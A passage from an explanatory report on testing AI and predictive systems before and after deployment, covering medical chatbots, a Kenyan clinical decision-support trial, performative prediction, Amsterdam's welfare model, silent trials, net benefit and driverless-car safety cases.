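Some of the loss happened before the models could answer. In 16 of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues examined, the user's first message left out important information, and only seven of those users added more symptoms later. As a result, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, well below their success rate when given the full scenario. Users then missed about half of those correct suggestions. The models typically offered two or three possible conditions, only 34% of them correct, and people were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones. In one case, two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage to the model in very similar words, but one received advice to seek emergency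 care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Two tests without human participants would not have predicted these results. In several cases, a model answered over 80% of the exam questions about a scenario's conditions correctly, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the scenario right. When another language model played the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but it did well on different scenarios than people did. A clinic that checked a chatbot against its own patients' complete records would also fail to predict how well the chatbot works for those patients, since patients don't type in complete records.

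The participants weren't ill, and someone with a frightening headache might try harder or might describe it worse. The models also date from 2024. Newer ones surely have more medical knowledge, but the problem with incomplete descriptions seems to persist. *CARE-Bench* (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5, and found that their responses still often left out questions needed to fill gaps in the description. They commonly recommended non-urgent care when the description had too little information to support any advice. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites an evaluation in which ChatGPT Health directed more than half of emergencies to an assessment within 24 to 48 hours instead of an emergency department. In borderline cases, its advice also shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when family or friends played down the symptoms.

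Doctors work around this by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites an old study of 80 new outpatients, in which the doctor's diagnosis after reading the referral letter and taking a history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

### Better notes but no clear benefit in Kenya

Trained staff might use a model better than the public does. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested this at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi run by a company called Penda Health. Most of the care there comes from clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. The study randomly gave 52 of them a tool called AI Consult, while 51 worked without it. The tool used GPT-4o to check each officer's notes automatically and showed a green, yellow or red signal. The clinics had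 already partly fitted it to the setting by instructing it to follow Kenyan guidelines.

Doctors who reviewed 2,000 consultations rated the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans more highly when officers had the tool. The odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. But treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. Failure included coming back with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis.

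The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but after adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower. The reversal is probably because the two groups' patients were spread very unevenly across the clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it, while another supplied 90 with it and 585 without. The 95% confidence interval for the adjusted odds ratio ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the tool may have made no difference.

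Officers often didn't take the advice, which may partly explain the gap between ratings and results. Reviewers judged 92% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts to be mostly or entirely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of those cases and not at all in 23.2%, and the reviewers thought their choice was justified in only 28.4%. The better ratings may also overstate the improvement in care, because officers could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, and the reviewers judged the notes. The trial found no clear difference in the particular treatments it looked at, such as antibiotics for fever.

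The opposite objection is that the trial was too small to detect a worthwhile benefit. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from a tool that only comments on notes. By a rough calculation on the same assumptions, detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would require about 32,000 patients. Deaths and hospital admissions were rarer, at 14 patients with the tool and 17 without. The team's advisers estimated that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest change in these events.

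This defence seems fair. The estimate for treatment failure ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The model cost about four cents per patient, so the benefit could still be large enough for many clinics to pay for it. The trial's 14-day window may also have been too short to capture some benefits. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer credited the tool with prompting her to catch a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home, and a case like that might not show up as a treatment failure within two weeks. But the trial was also too small to exclude rare harms, and Penda's clinics already had regular audits and feedback, so the results may differ at clinics without them.

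### When an alert prevents what it predicted

If staff do act on an accurate alert, its predictions can later look too high. Suppose the intensive care alert flags 100 patients, each with a 50% risk of needing intensive care, and prompt treatment halves that risk. Only 25 of them then need intensive care, so the hospital's records show 25 cases where the alert had predicted 50.

An analyst who took those records at face value would lower the score for such patients to 25%. If the threshold is 30%, the next 100 such patients set off no alert and get no early treatment, and 50 of them need intensive care. The analyst would then raise the score again. No score is right in this hospital, because 25% of these patients need intensive care when the score is above the threshold and 50% do when it is below.

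*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) develops a general theory of predictions that change what they predict. In its notation, D(θ) is the data that result from using a model with parameters θ. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on D(θ) gives back the same θ. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower average error when each is judged on the data that its own use produces.

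In a gentler version of the example, staff treat patients with higher scores more intensively, so that a score of *p* leads to an actual risk of 0.5 − 0.5*p*. Starting from 0.50, retraining on the latest outcomes gives 0.25, then 0.375, then 0.3125, and the scores settle at one third, the stable point where the score equals the risk it leads to. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges in this way when the data respond weakly enough to the model and the measure of error has a suitable shape.

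A stable score isn't necessarily optimal, though. Average squared error is lowest at a score of 0.375, even though that score leads to a risk of 0.3125. The higher score prompts more treatment, which makes the outcome rarer and slightly easier to predict. Neither score is best for the patients. If treatment were harmless and staff kept believing the scores, patients would do best with a score of 100%, which would be wrong for every patient because none would need intensive care.

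Predictions can also help cause the outcomes they predict. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that a higher bail amount, set because a defendant seems likely to reoffend, can make reoffending more likely. A family flagged by the Allegheny tool comes under closer scrutiny, which raises the chance that the authorities will remove a child. In both cases, the harm makes the model look more accurate. The sepsis alerts may also have looked slightly more accurate when they led doctors to order the tests and drugs that count towards the definition of sepsis.

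Records from before a system was introduced have a related problem, because people were already acting on their own predictions. Wang and colleagues describe a hospital model that predicted a lower risk of readmission for patients with asthma. Those patients were more likely to go to intensive care, where better treatment reduced their risk. Such a model could be perfectly calibrated as long as the hospital kept treating asthma patients that way, but dangerous if the hospital used it to decide who could do without intensive care. To separate a model's accuracy from the effects of acting on its predictions, a hospital needs comparable patients whose treatment the model didn't influence.

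### Amsterdam's welfare check

A 2025 investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw described Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair system, called Smart Check, for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. The system learned from the city's past investigations and did not use applicants' nationality or gender as inputs. Early tests still showed that it wrongly flagged people with a migrant background more often than others. The developers largely removed this difference by reweighting the training cases.

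In 2023 the city tried Smart Check on new applications, and the system was biased again, this time wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. It also did no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating, and the city ended the project.

It isn't clear why the bias changed direction. A short pilot produces few wrongful flags in each group, so chance may partly explain the change. The new applicants may also have differed from the people in the old files, whom caseworkers had chosen to investigate.

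Fairness between groups also depends on something that recalibration can't settle. For any group:

share of innocent people flagged = sensitivity × (1 − positive predictive value) / positive predictive value × prevalence / (1 − prevalence)

Suppose a system catches 60% of the faulty applications in each of two groups, and half of its flags in each group are correct. If 20% of applications in the first group are faulty, the system flags 15% of the innocent applicants in that group. If 10% are faulty in the second group, it flags 6.7% of the innocent applicants. Changing the thresholds to equalize those two rates would make the flags less reliable in one group, or make the system catch a smaller share of that group's faulty applications. The city has to decide which inequality it can accept, and reconsider that decision whenever the mix of applicants changes.

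### Should anyone decide by predicting people?

Wang and colleagues think such failures belong to a whole class of systems, which they call predictive optimization. These systems use machine learning to predict an individual's future, and the predictions are used to make decisions about that person. The definition covers sepsis alerts and COMPAS, which American courts use to judge the risk of releasing defendants before trial. It doesn't cover reading mammograms for existing cancers or forecasting the weather.

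They searched 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and checked eight important ones against seven objections:

- a good prediction may not lead to a good decision
- the target may be a poor proxy
- the training data may not match the setting
- social outcomes are hard to predict
- errors fall unevenly on different groups
- people can't effectively contest decisions
- people may change their behaviour to get a better score

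Wang and colleagues found at least some evidence for every objection in every case, though for one life insurance product all of it was partial or circumstantial. They concluded that predictive optimization systems should count as illegitimate until their developers show otherwise. In the 2024 journal version they put this differently, saying that predictive optimization fails on its own terms.

Local calibration mainly addresses the third objection. The Public Safety Assessment, another tool for pre-trial decisions, drew on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. In some places that used it, the rate of violent reoffending was less than a tenth of the rate in those data, so its thresholds led courts to detain too many people. Local data could correct that. But if a college's model correctly predicts that a student will drop out, and the college offers extra tutoring to a student who is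 leaving to move to another city, local data wouldn't help because the prediction was already right.

Kleinberg and colleagues had earlier taken a more favourable view, arguing that many policy problems need only a good prediction, much as someone deciding whether to take an umbrella needs only to know if it will rain. Their main example was hip and knee replacement, which brings months of pain before any benefit, so a patient who dies within a year gains little. They calculated that replacing the riskiest 10% of recipients with lower-risk patients would avoid 10,512 futile operations but postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived.

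Wang and colleagues object that for each futile operation avoided, nearly four people would miss out on surgery because of a wrong prediction. That comparison leaves out the patients who would get the operations instead. If the number of operations is fixed, somebody has to wait, and about 21% of the high-risk group would have died within the year. Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the model predicts death, not how much pain an operation would relieve or how much a patient wants it. Two people with the same risk of dying could differ greatly in both.

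Some of the cases also look easier to fix than one would expect from the general verdict. One of the eight products comes from Optum, which sells the kind of health risk score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. In their study, changing what the score predicted removed much of the bias. Wang and colleagues also count Epic's first sepsis model among past failures, but the second version has ranked patients considerably better.

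Wang and colleagues accept that the usual alternatives also have faults, since human judgement can be inconsistent and biased, and officials often set eligibility rules without testing them. But they see advantages in simple categories. When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce, American states gave priority to groups such as older people and healthcare workers. People could understand and debate these categories in a way they couldn't with individual risk scores. For college admissions, they suggest a lottery among all applicants who meet a minimum standard.

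Some of the same researchers, with many others, later took a more constructive approach in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), which treats introducing a predictive system as a policy change to be judged by its effects on people. By that standard, a system has to do better than whatever it replaces. Wang and colleagues allow that even a flawed system might be legitimate if every alternative, including having no system, would cause serious harm. Amsterdam had caseworkers as an alternative and returned to using them.

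## What should be tested before a system is relied on, and afterwards?

Amsterdam tried Smart Check on new applications before relying on it, and found that it did no better than the city's caseworkers. A deployer can catch most problems by testing a system before relying on it, but no single test catches them all. Some problems show up in old records with known outcomes, some only on live data, and some only once people act on the output.

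The sequence below runs from cheap, harmless tests to expensive ones that affect real people. There is no standard version. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, describes research on clinical systems after development as scattered and inconsistent in its terminology. *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI Incorporating Validation Strategies* (2026) covers published frameworks that differ so widely that health systems struggle to choose one. The table applies the sequence to the intensive care alert on the general ward, where 2% of patients need intensive care. The numbers are illustrative.

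| Stage | Question | Data and measures | Acceptance rule | Grounds for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past records | Would the alert have worked here? | Last year's 10,000 patients; sensitivity, false alerts, calibration, net benefit | Catches 80% of cases, with at most six false alerts per correct one | Staff can't reconstruct an input or the outcome |
| Silent trial | Does it work on live data? | Three months of new patients; the same measures, plus missing or late scores | The same rule, and a timely score for 98% of patients | Twice as many alerts as past records predicted |
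| Limited live use | What do staff do with it? | One ward, with the usual checks still in place; response times, ignored alerts, workload | Nurses reach 80% of flagged patients within 15 minutes | An alert contributes to harm, or other patients wait longer |
| Controlled comparison | Are patients better off? | Wards or weeks chosen at random to have alerts; deaths, days in intensive care | An improvement large enough to justify the cost | Clear harm, or no realistic chance of showing a benefit |
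| Monitoring | Does it still work? | Every patient; weekly alert rate, outcomes as they arrive | Results stay within limits set at launch | A result outside the limits that nobody can explain |

### Writing the rule down first

Testing on past records puts nobody at risk and can be quick. It shows how well the system ranks local patients, whether its probabilities are right for them, and how many alerts staff would receive each shift. The hospital should write down what results it will accept before it sees them, because almost any result can look good enough afterwards.

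*Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis*, a 2016 paper, describes a model meant to find 80% of sepsis patients within an hour of their admission to an emergency department, with no more than 15 false alerts a day. The developers built it on 132,748 visits from 2006 to 2008 and tested it on 93,733 visits from April 2009 to June 2010. In the test, its false positive rate was 4.7%, or about 10 false alerts a day, well within the limit, but it caught only 76.4% of cases. The developers still judged that it had performed adequately.

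They may have been right, since the shortfall could be chance and the test period also included an influenza pandemic. If sepsis was as common as in the earlier records, the test period included about 390 cases, and the 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity would run from about 72% to 81%. But a complete rule would have settled in advance whether 76% was a pass. A stricter hospital could require the whole interval to be above 80%. With 390 cases, the measured sensitivity would then have to be about 84%.

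Past records can also be tidier than live data. Staff may enter or correct values hours later, and a record may include a laboratory result without showing when it became available. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* (Lee, In and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 publications on models that predict lung and breathing problems around surgery. Only nine of them tested a model on another institution's data. Two models performed substantially worse when their developers tested them on later patients at the same institution.

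### Net benefit

An alert that catches more patients usually also raises more false alarms. Net benefit puts both on one scale:

net benefit = TP/*n* − (FP/*n*) × *p*ₜ/(1 − *p*ₜ)

TP is the number of correct alerts, FP the number of false ones and *n* the number of patients. The threshold probability, *p*ₜ, is the risk at which the hospital thinks acting is just worthwhile, and it equals *a*/(*a* + *b*) in the earlier rule for choosing a threshold. When *p*ₜ is 10%, each false alert cancels out a ninth of a correct one.

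Suppose a system raises 60 correct and 200 false alerts among 1,000 patients. At a threshold probability (*p*ₜ) of 10%, its net benefit is 0.060 − 0.200 × 0.111, or about 0.038, which is equivalent to finding 38 patients per 1,000 with no false alerts. Whether the hospital should use the system depends on how this compares with the alternatives, including flagging everyone or no one.

| Net benefit | If 80 of the 1,000 have the condition | If 150 of the 1,000 have it |
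|---|---|---|
| Using the system | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| Flagging everyone | −0.022 | 0.056 |
| Flagging no one | 0 | 0 |

When 150 patients have the condition, the system misses 90 of them, and the hospital would do better to check everybody. Using the system is better than flagging no one when its positive predictive value is above *p*ₜ, the lowest risk at which the hospital would act. Here the positive predictive value is 23%, so a hospital that wouldn't act on a risk below 25% would be better off without the alerts.

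The 2021 results for Epic's first sepsis model at Michigan look poor on this measure. With 843 correct and 6,128 false alerts in 38,455 stays, the model's net benefit at a *p*ₜ of 10% was about 0.004. If only the 183 alerts for patients whose treatment was late count as correct, the net benefit falls to −0.015, which is worse than having no alerts. The model's AUROC of 0.63 means it ranked patients badly, but a hospital can't tell from that figure whether it would be better off without the model.

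Staff may disagree about *p*ₜ, so analysts often plot net benefit over a range of values, a method called decision curve analysis. It is still uncommon in some fields. *Prediction Models for In-Hospital Delirium Using Routinely Collected Electronic Health Record Data* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) covers 29 studies of models that predict acute confusion in hospital patients. Of these, 24 reported discrimination on internal data, 12 reported it on external data, 15 reported calibration, and three reported a decision curve. Huang and colleagues concluded that none of the algorithms was ready for routine use.

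Net benefit is still a calculation about alerts. It assumes that staff respond to them and that responding helps.

### A silent trial in Toronto

In a silent trial, also called a shadow trial or silent evaluation, the hospital runs the system on live cases but hides the output from the people treating the patients. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, consider the lack of local evidence on performance, equity and safety a major gap.

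*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one such trial at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children. The team had built a neural network to predict from ultrasound images which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on a random fifth of the original data. In the silent trial, which ran from August to December 2020, its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance, and it flagged every kidney.

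The main cause of the low AUROC on the new images was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs before analysing them, the AUROC rose to 0.85. The team had first suspected a change in the patients, because the new ones were younger, at 35 weeks on average instead of 61, and a larger share of their obstructed kidneys were on the right. But adding age and side to the network's inputs raised the AUROC only to 0.51.

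A hospital that compared only its patients with the training population would have found real differences, but correcting for them would not have fixed the problem, and neither would recalibrating the probabilities.

Kwong and colleagues had already used the trial's cases to find the fault, so those cases could no longer provide a fair test. They therefore retrained the network on the old and new data together and ran a second silent trial, in which the AUROC was 0.91. The threshold was still slightly off. They had set it to catch 90% of obstructed kidneys, but it caught 97%, and the specificity was 0.54, compared with 0.69 in the original test. A doctor who wanted to spare infants unnecessary tests might have preferred a different threshold.

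A silent trial can also show whether a system fits into a working day. Kwong and colleagues suggest measuring how long staff take to enter the data and whether this slows the clinic down. In Toronto, a prediction took less than a minute. But researchers uploaded the images separately, so the trial didn't test an automatic connection like the one that later failed in Aberdeen. A hospital that plans to connect a system directly to its records should run the silent trial through that connection.

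Hiding the output also means that nobody learns how staff would respond to it. *AI as an intervention*, a 2025 article, recommends using silent trials to learn how well a model performs on data that differ naturally from its training data, as measured by an early outcome that correlates with the outcome of interest. The hospital should also decide beforehand what to do if a hidden score seems to identify a patient in danger whom staff have missed. Revealing the score would mean the trial was no longer fully silent, but few doctors would agree to withhold it.

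### What a run without failures proves

Suppose a system gets through *n* cases without a serious failure. If its true failure rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of such a run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a system handles 300 test cases without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit is about three divided by the number of cases. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence takes about 3,000 cases without a failure, or about 4,700 if one failure occurs.

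Only cases in which the failure could have happened count towards *n*. To show that the intensive care alert misses fewer than 1 in 20 of the patients it should catch, the general ward would need 60 such patients in a row without a miss. At 2% prevalence, this would take about 3,000 admissions.

The Toronto results show how a perfect score from a few cases can mislead. Kwong and colleagues checked the final network for bias and reported a sensitivity of 100% for girls, with a confidence interval from 100% to 100%. But the second silent trial included only six images of obstructed kidneys from girls. With six cases, the exact formula allows a miss rate of up to 39%. The true uncertainty is probably larger because some patients contributed several images. All 75 images of obstructed kidneys came from 28 patients, and a network that gets a child's first scan right will probably get the second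 one right.

The cases must also come from the setting where the system is used. If the 3,000 clean cases come from another hospital, or from before a scanner update, they put an upper bound on the failure rate only for that hospital or that period.

### Faster treatment in a children's emergency department

A hospital can limit the risk of early live use by starting on one ward and giving someone the authority to switch the system off. Staff also need to keep doing their usual checks as a fallback, even when the system seems reliable. This stage can show whether alerts change what staff do, even if the model is weaker than its vendor claimed.

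*Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (Kandaswamy, Orenstein and colleagues, 2025) reports on a commercial model at two emergency departments in a large children's health system. When a child's score crossed the threshold, an alert interrupted the nurse, and the clinical team met to discuss whether the child had sepsis. The hospital had tailored the model to its own way of working. When the researchers measured it with the threshold and timing used in practice, its predictive performance was substantially below the vendor's figures.

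| | Before the alert | With the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency visits | 268,102 | 331,061 |
| Children with sepsis | 741 (0.28%) | 1,114 (0.34%) |
| Average time to first antibiotic | 112 minutes | 102 minutes |
| Deaths within 30 days | 45 (6.1%) | 52 (4.7%) |
| Admitted to intensive care | 87% | 84% |

Children also received their first rapid dose of fluid 16.7 minutes sooner (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 31.8 minutes). The evidence for faster antibiotics was borderline. The differences in deaths and intensive care admissions could easily be due to chance, and the average number of days free of intensive care worsened slightly, from six to five.

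The faster treatment is encouraging, since an alert that prompts a team to meet could plausibly cause it. But the study compared two periods, and other things may have changed between them. The share of visits with recorded sepsis rose by about a fifth, so deaths may have fallen partly because the recorded cases were milder. The same doubt applied to the earlier study of Epic's alert.

A longer study of the same kind is unlikely to settle the question. By a rough calculation, it would need about 4,000 children with sepsis in each period to reliably detect a fall in deaths from 6.1% to 4.7%, which would take about 14 years at the rate these departments saw them.

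### Comparing outcomes at random

A randomised trial avoids the problem of comparing different periods, because chance decides who gets the system. Han, Acosta and colleagues, in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, reviewed 86 such trials and found that 70 of them (81%) had a positive result for the main outcome. The share of all medical AI systems that help patients may be lower, because researchers tend to choose promising systems for trials and disappointing results are less likely to be published. The main outcome may also be something other than patients' health, such as the number of abnormalities a doctor finds.

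*AI as an intervention* notes that randomised trials are expensive. A hospital can reduce the cost by randomly switching alerts on or off for whole wards or weeks and using outcomes it already records. This needs more patients than randomising individuals, because patients on the same ward or in the same week tend to have similar outcomes. The Kenyan trial enrolled more than 9,000 patients and still left the effect on treatment failure uncertain, so most hospitals couldn't settle such a question alone.

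A small hospital can reasonably rely on a good trial elsewhere as evidence of benefit, provided it checks that the steps that led to the benefit also happen locally. If nurses in the trial reached flagged patients within ten minutes and the hospital's nurses take an hour, the trial's result may not apply, even if the model ranks the hospital's patients well.

### Should local tests replace external validation?

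In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue that medicine relies too heavily on tests at a few outside hospitals. Researchers often choose those hospitals because their data are available, and a model that passes there may still fail elsewhere. They propose "recurring local validation" instead. Each hospital would test a model on its own past records, run it silently, fine-tune it on data from the silent run and keep testing it after launch. They point out that companies outside medicine already monitor and update their models routinely.

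Their argument is strongest for models whose inputs partly describe how a hospital works, such as the times at which staff order tests. They write that if a model predicted readmissions equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, one would have to ask how, when patients, care and record-keeping differ so much.

The preprint *All models are local* (2023) responds to the objection that a hospital without data could safely adopt a model tested on a similar population. It argues that nobody has a validated measure of similarity between populations, and that two hospitals with similar patients may still have different equipment and procedures. It therefore favors a pilot phase even then.

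The staff time required is a more serious objection. Suppose a member of staff needs 15 minutes to read a patient's notes and decide whether the outcome occurred. Reviewing 860 patients, the number given earlier for a rough estimate of a 10% outcome rate, would take 215 hours. A hospital that did this every year for 20 models would need at least two full-time reviewers. The work takes much less time if the records already contain the outcome, as with admission to intensive care, so this objection matters most for outcomes that require judgement.

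Small samples are harder to overcome. If a clinic has 20 patients with the outcome and the system catches 18, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 68% to 99%. The clinic could easily reject a good system or accept a bad one on that evidence. Results from other hospitals would help it interpret its own. Youssef and colleagues consider even small amounts of local data useful for adapting a model, but the clinic would then need more cases to check whether the adaptation worked.

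Giving up external validation would also leave buyers with less evidence about whether a model works at other sites. Hospitals want some of that evidence before they spend months on local tests, and results from several sites show how much performance varies. Michigan's local validation of Epic's first sepsis model also served as an external validation for every other customer. It was so useful to them because the researchers published it. If hospitals kept their local test results to themselves, each would have to find the same faults on its own.

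The preprint goes too far when it suggests that external validation "may not even be necessary". A hospital should use local testing to decide whether to rely on a system, but external results help it choose which system to test and how suspicious to be. If hospitals published their local results in a common format, much of the conflict between local testing and external validation would disappear.

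### Watching a system in use

Monitoring is easiest when outcomes arrive quickly. The ward learns within a day whether a flagged patient needed intensive care, but a breast screening service has to wait far longer. Until outcomes arrive, a hospital can watch the inputs and alerts for sudden changes, such as missing blood tests or a jump in the number of patients flagged.

The hospital needs to allow for chance when it sets limits on the weekly number of alerts. If the ward sees 500 patients a week, it should expect about 58 alerts. Chance alone would take the number below 37 or above 79 only about once in seven years. But a hospital that watched 20 unrelated measures with limits this wide would still get a false alarm roughly every four months. With narrower limits, it would detect problems sooner but spend more time investigating false alarms.

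Input drift, a change in the inputs, doesn't necessarily make a system worse. Winter brings more patients with influenza, and the model may handle them well. It is more dangerous to assume that a system still works because its inputs haven't changed. Performance can fall while the records look the same, as on the two wards with identical records described earlier. The hospital therefore needs to track outcomes, including those of patients the system didn't flag. Choosing these patients purely at random is inefficient when misses are rare. On the general ward, two of every 884 unflagged patients need intensive care, so reviewing 50 a month would find a miss about once every nine months.

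Staff responses to alerts make outcomes harder to interpret. If treatment halves the risk for flagged patients, half of the correct alerts will look false. One remedy is to withhold a small share of alerts at random and compare the results. Suppose the hospital flags 1,000 patients a year, each with a 50% risk of needing intensive care, and withholds 100 of those alerts. About 50 of those 100 patients will need intensive care, instead of 25 if staff had received the alerts. The 25 extra admissions are hard to justify once the hospital knows that the alert works. A randomised comparison at launch would produce the same information and is easier to defend, because nobody yet knows whether the alert helps.

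A new version of the software, or a copy that the developer has retrained, should go through the tests on past records and the silent trial again, even if monitoring shows nothing wrong.

### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

Several tools are designed to estimate a model's performance from unlabelled cases. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) presents one called MOVAL, which uses the confidence score that a classifier gives each answer. If the scores are accurate and average 80% over 1,000 images, about 800 of the answers should be correct.

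Neural networks are often overconfident, so MOVAL first adjusts their confidence on labelled cases from the original setting. It adjusts each possible prediction separately, because a network trained mostly on harmless moles may have too much confidence when it predicts "harmless" and too little when it predicts "cancer". It then applies the same adjustments to the new, unlabelled images. The version that Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues recommend averages several such estimates.

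They tested it on three classification tasks with 197 changes of setting. Most of the changes were artificial distortions of ordinary photographs, but seven were collections of skin images from other sources. The table shows the average size of the error in each estimate, in percentage points.

| Quantity estimated | MOVAL | Best existing method |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Sensitivity | 15.8 | 19.4 |
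| Positive predictive value | 24.1 | 27.3 |

The tool is therefore least reliable for the figures that hospitals using alerts usually care about most. If it estimated that 40% of alerts were correct and its error was of average size, the true figure would be 16% or 64%. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues advise against relying on the tool alone where false positives matter most, for example where they would lead to biopsies.

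The estimates also depend on assumptions. MOVAL is mainly for changes in how a hospital acquires its images, such as a new scanner or protocol. The labels should mean the same thing in both settings, and the patients should come from similar regions and groups, with similar patterns of disease. The method tolerates some difference in prevalence but works best when there is none. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues acknowledge that any such tool needs assumptions, and they offer no guarantee under arbitrary shifts.

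The scanner update in Aberdeen probably came close to meeting these conditions, because the women and the meaning of "cancer" stayed the same. A change in the definition of sepsis would not meet them, and it might be undetectable from the patient records alone. A low estimate is a good reason to investigate, but a high one isn't enough to approve a system. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues recommend a manual review or more labelling when the estimate falls below the acceptance level, when different confidence measures disagree strongly, or when the estimated prevalence moves far from its original value.

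### How much testing is enough?

The right amount of testing depends on how much harm an error does, whether anyone can undo it, and how soon the deployer finds out. A post office can start using an address reader on a small share of its mail after a short test, because a misdirected letter does little harm and usually comes back within days. The post office can learn most of what it needs to know from live use.

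Replacing the second reader in breast screening is at the other extreme, because a missed cancer can be fatal and the service may not learn of it for years. Suppose a programme screens 50,000 women a year and outcomes take three years to arrive. If it introduced the system everywhere at once, it would have screened 150,000 women before it had full results for the first. Slow feedback is therefore a reason for a long silent trial and a gradual expansion.

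The system's role matters as much as the software. In Aberdeen, when Mia wrongly flagged a woman the readers had cleared, the usual result was an extra review. If Mia had replaced a reader, its misses would have mattered much more. A hospital that adds the intensive care alert to its rounds still has nurses looking for the patients the alert misses. If the hospital later cuts the rounds because the alert seems to work, it should treat this as a new use and test the alert again.

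The number of test cases a deployer needs also depends on how often it can tolerate a serious failure. If it can accept one in 100 cases, 300 cases in a row without a serious failure may be enough. If it can accept only one in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 such cases. A clinic with 1,000 patients a year would take 30 years to collect that many. It could pool its results with those of similar clinics, or use the system only where a person checks each decision before it can do harm.

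## How do driving, aviation and banking approve a system for a particular use?

Companies and regulators in driving, aviation and banking approve a system for stated uses and conditions rather than in general. In driving and aviation, where serious failures have to be far rarer than the one in 10,000 cases a clinic might accept, this mostly means keeping the system out of conditions nobody has tested. In banking, where it may take years to find out whether a loan decision was right, each bank checks a model against its own business.

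### Where a driverless car may go

A driverless car has an operational design domain, the stated conditions it is meant to work in. A taxi's domain might be mapped streets in Phoenix with speed limits up to 45 miles per hour, by day or night, in dry weather or light rain. The car should not start a trip that would take it outside the domain, and it should stop somewhere safe if the weather becomes worse than the domain allows. The licence for the Swiss breast screening system was much looser, because it covered a scanner on which the system performed poorly.

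A domain protects only against differences that somebody thought to list. For example, a domain defined by scanner model would not have excluded the updated machines in Aberdeen.

The developer also needs to show that the car is safe enough within its domain. A safety case is a structured argument for this, with evidence for each step. The main claim might be that a taxi's risk of injuring someone in Dallas is acceptably low. Narrower claims support it, for example that the car stops at red lights even when the sun is directly behind them. The evidence for each narrower claim comes from track tests, simulations or supervised driving. A reviewer can reject the case because a claim is missing, even if all its evidence is sound.

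Two standards guide this work. UL 4600 lists the subjects that a safety case for an autonomous product should cover, but sets no minimum mileage or pass mark. ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs when nothing has broken, for example when a working camera can't pick out a pedestrian against a low sun. Developers who follow it reduce the risk from known dangerous situations and search for unknown ones.

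### Why test miles aren't enough

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves by mileage alone. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If driverless cars had the same rate, the distance at which a run without any deaths would have only a 5% chance is:

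*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

This is the rule of three applied to miles instead of patients. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover the distance. If one person died along the way, the fleet would need to drive about 435 million miles.

Even then, the developer would have shown only that the cars were no worse than human drivers, and only for the software and roads in the test. A developer that changed its software every few months would have to restart the test after each change. A safety case therefore has to rely mostly on evidence that takes less time to collect.

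### Waymo's crash record

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. On its safety page, Waymo compares the taxis' crashes over 271.3 million miles with no one at the wheel, to the end of June 2026, with those of human drivers. The human crash rates come from police reports and mileage in the same areas, leave out freeways, and give more weight to the neighbourhoods where the taxis drive most. The last two columns below are calculated from Waymo's published rates and percentages.

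| | Miles (millions) | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Injury crashes per million miles, humans | Serious crashes expected at the human rate | Serious crashes, Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 9 | 1 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 33 | 2 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 10 | 0 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 4 | 0 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 2 | 0 |

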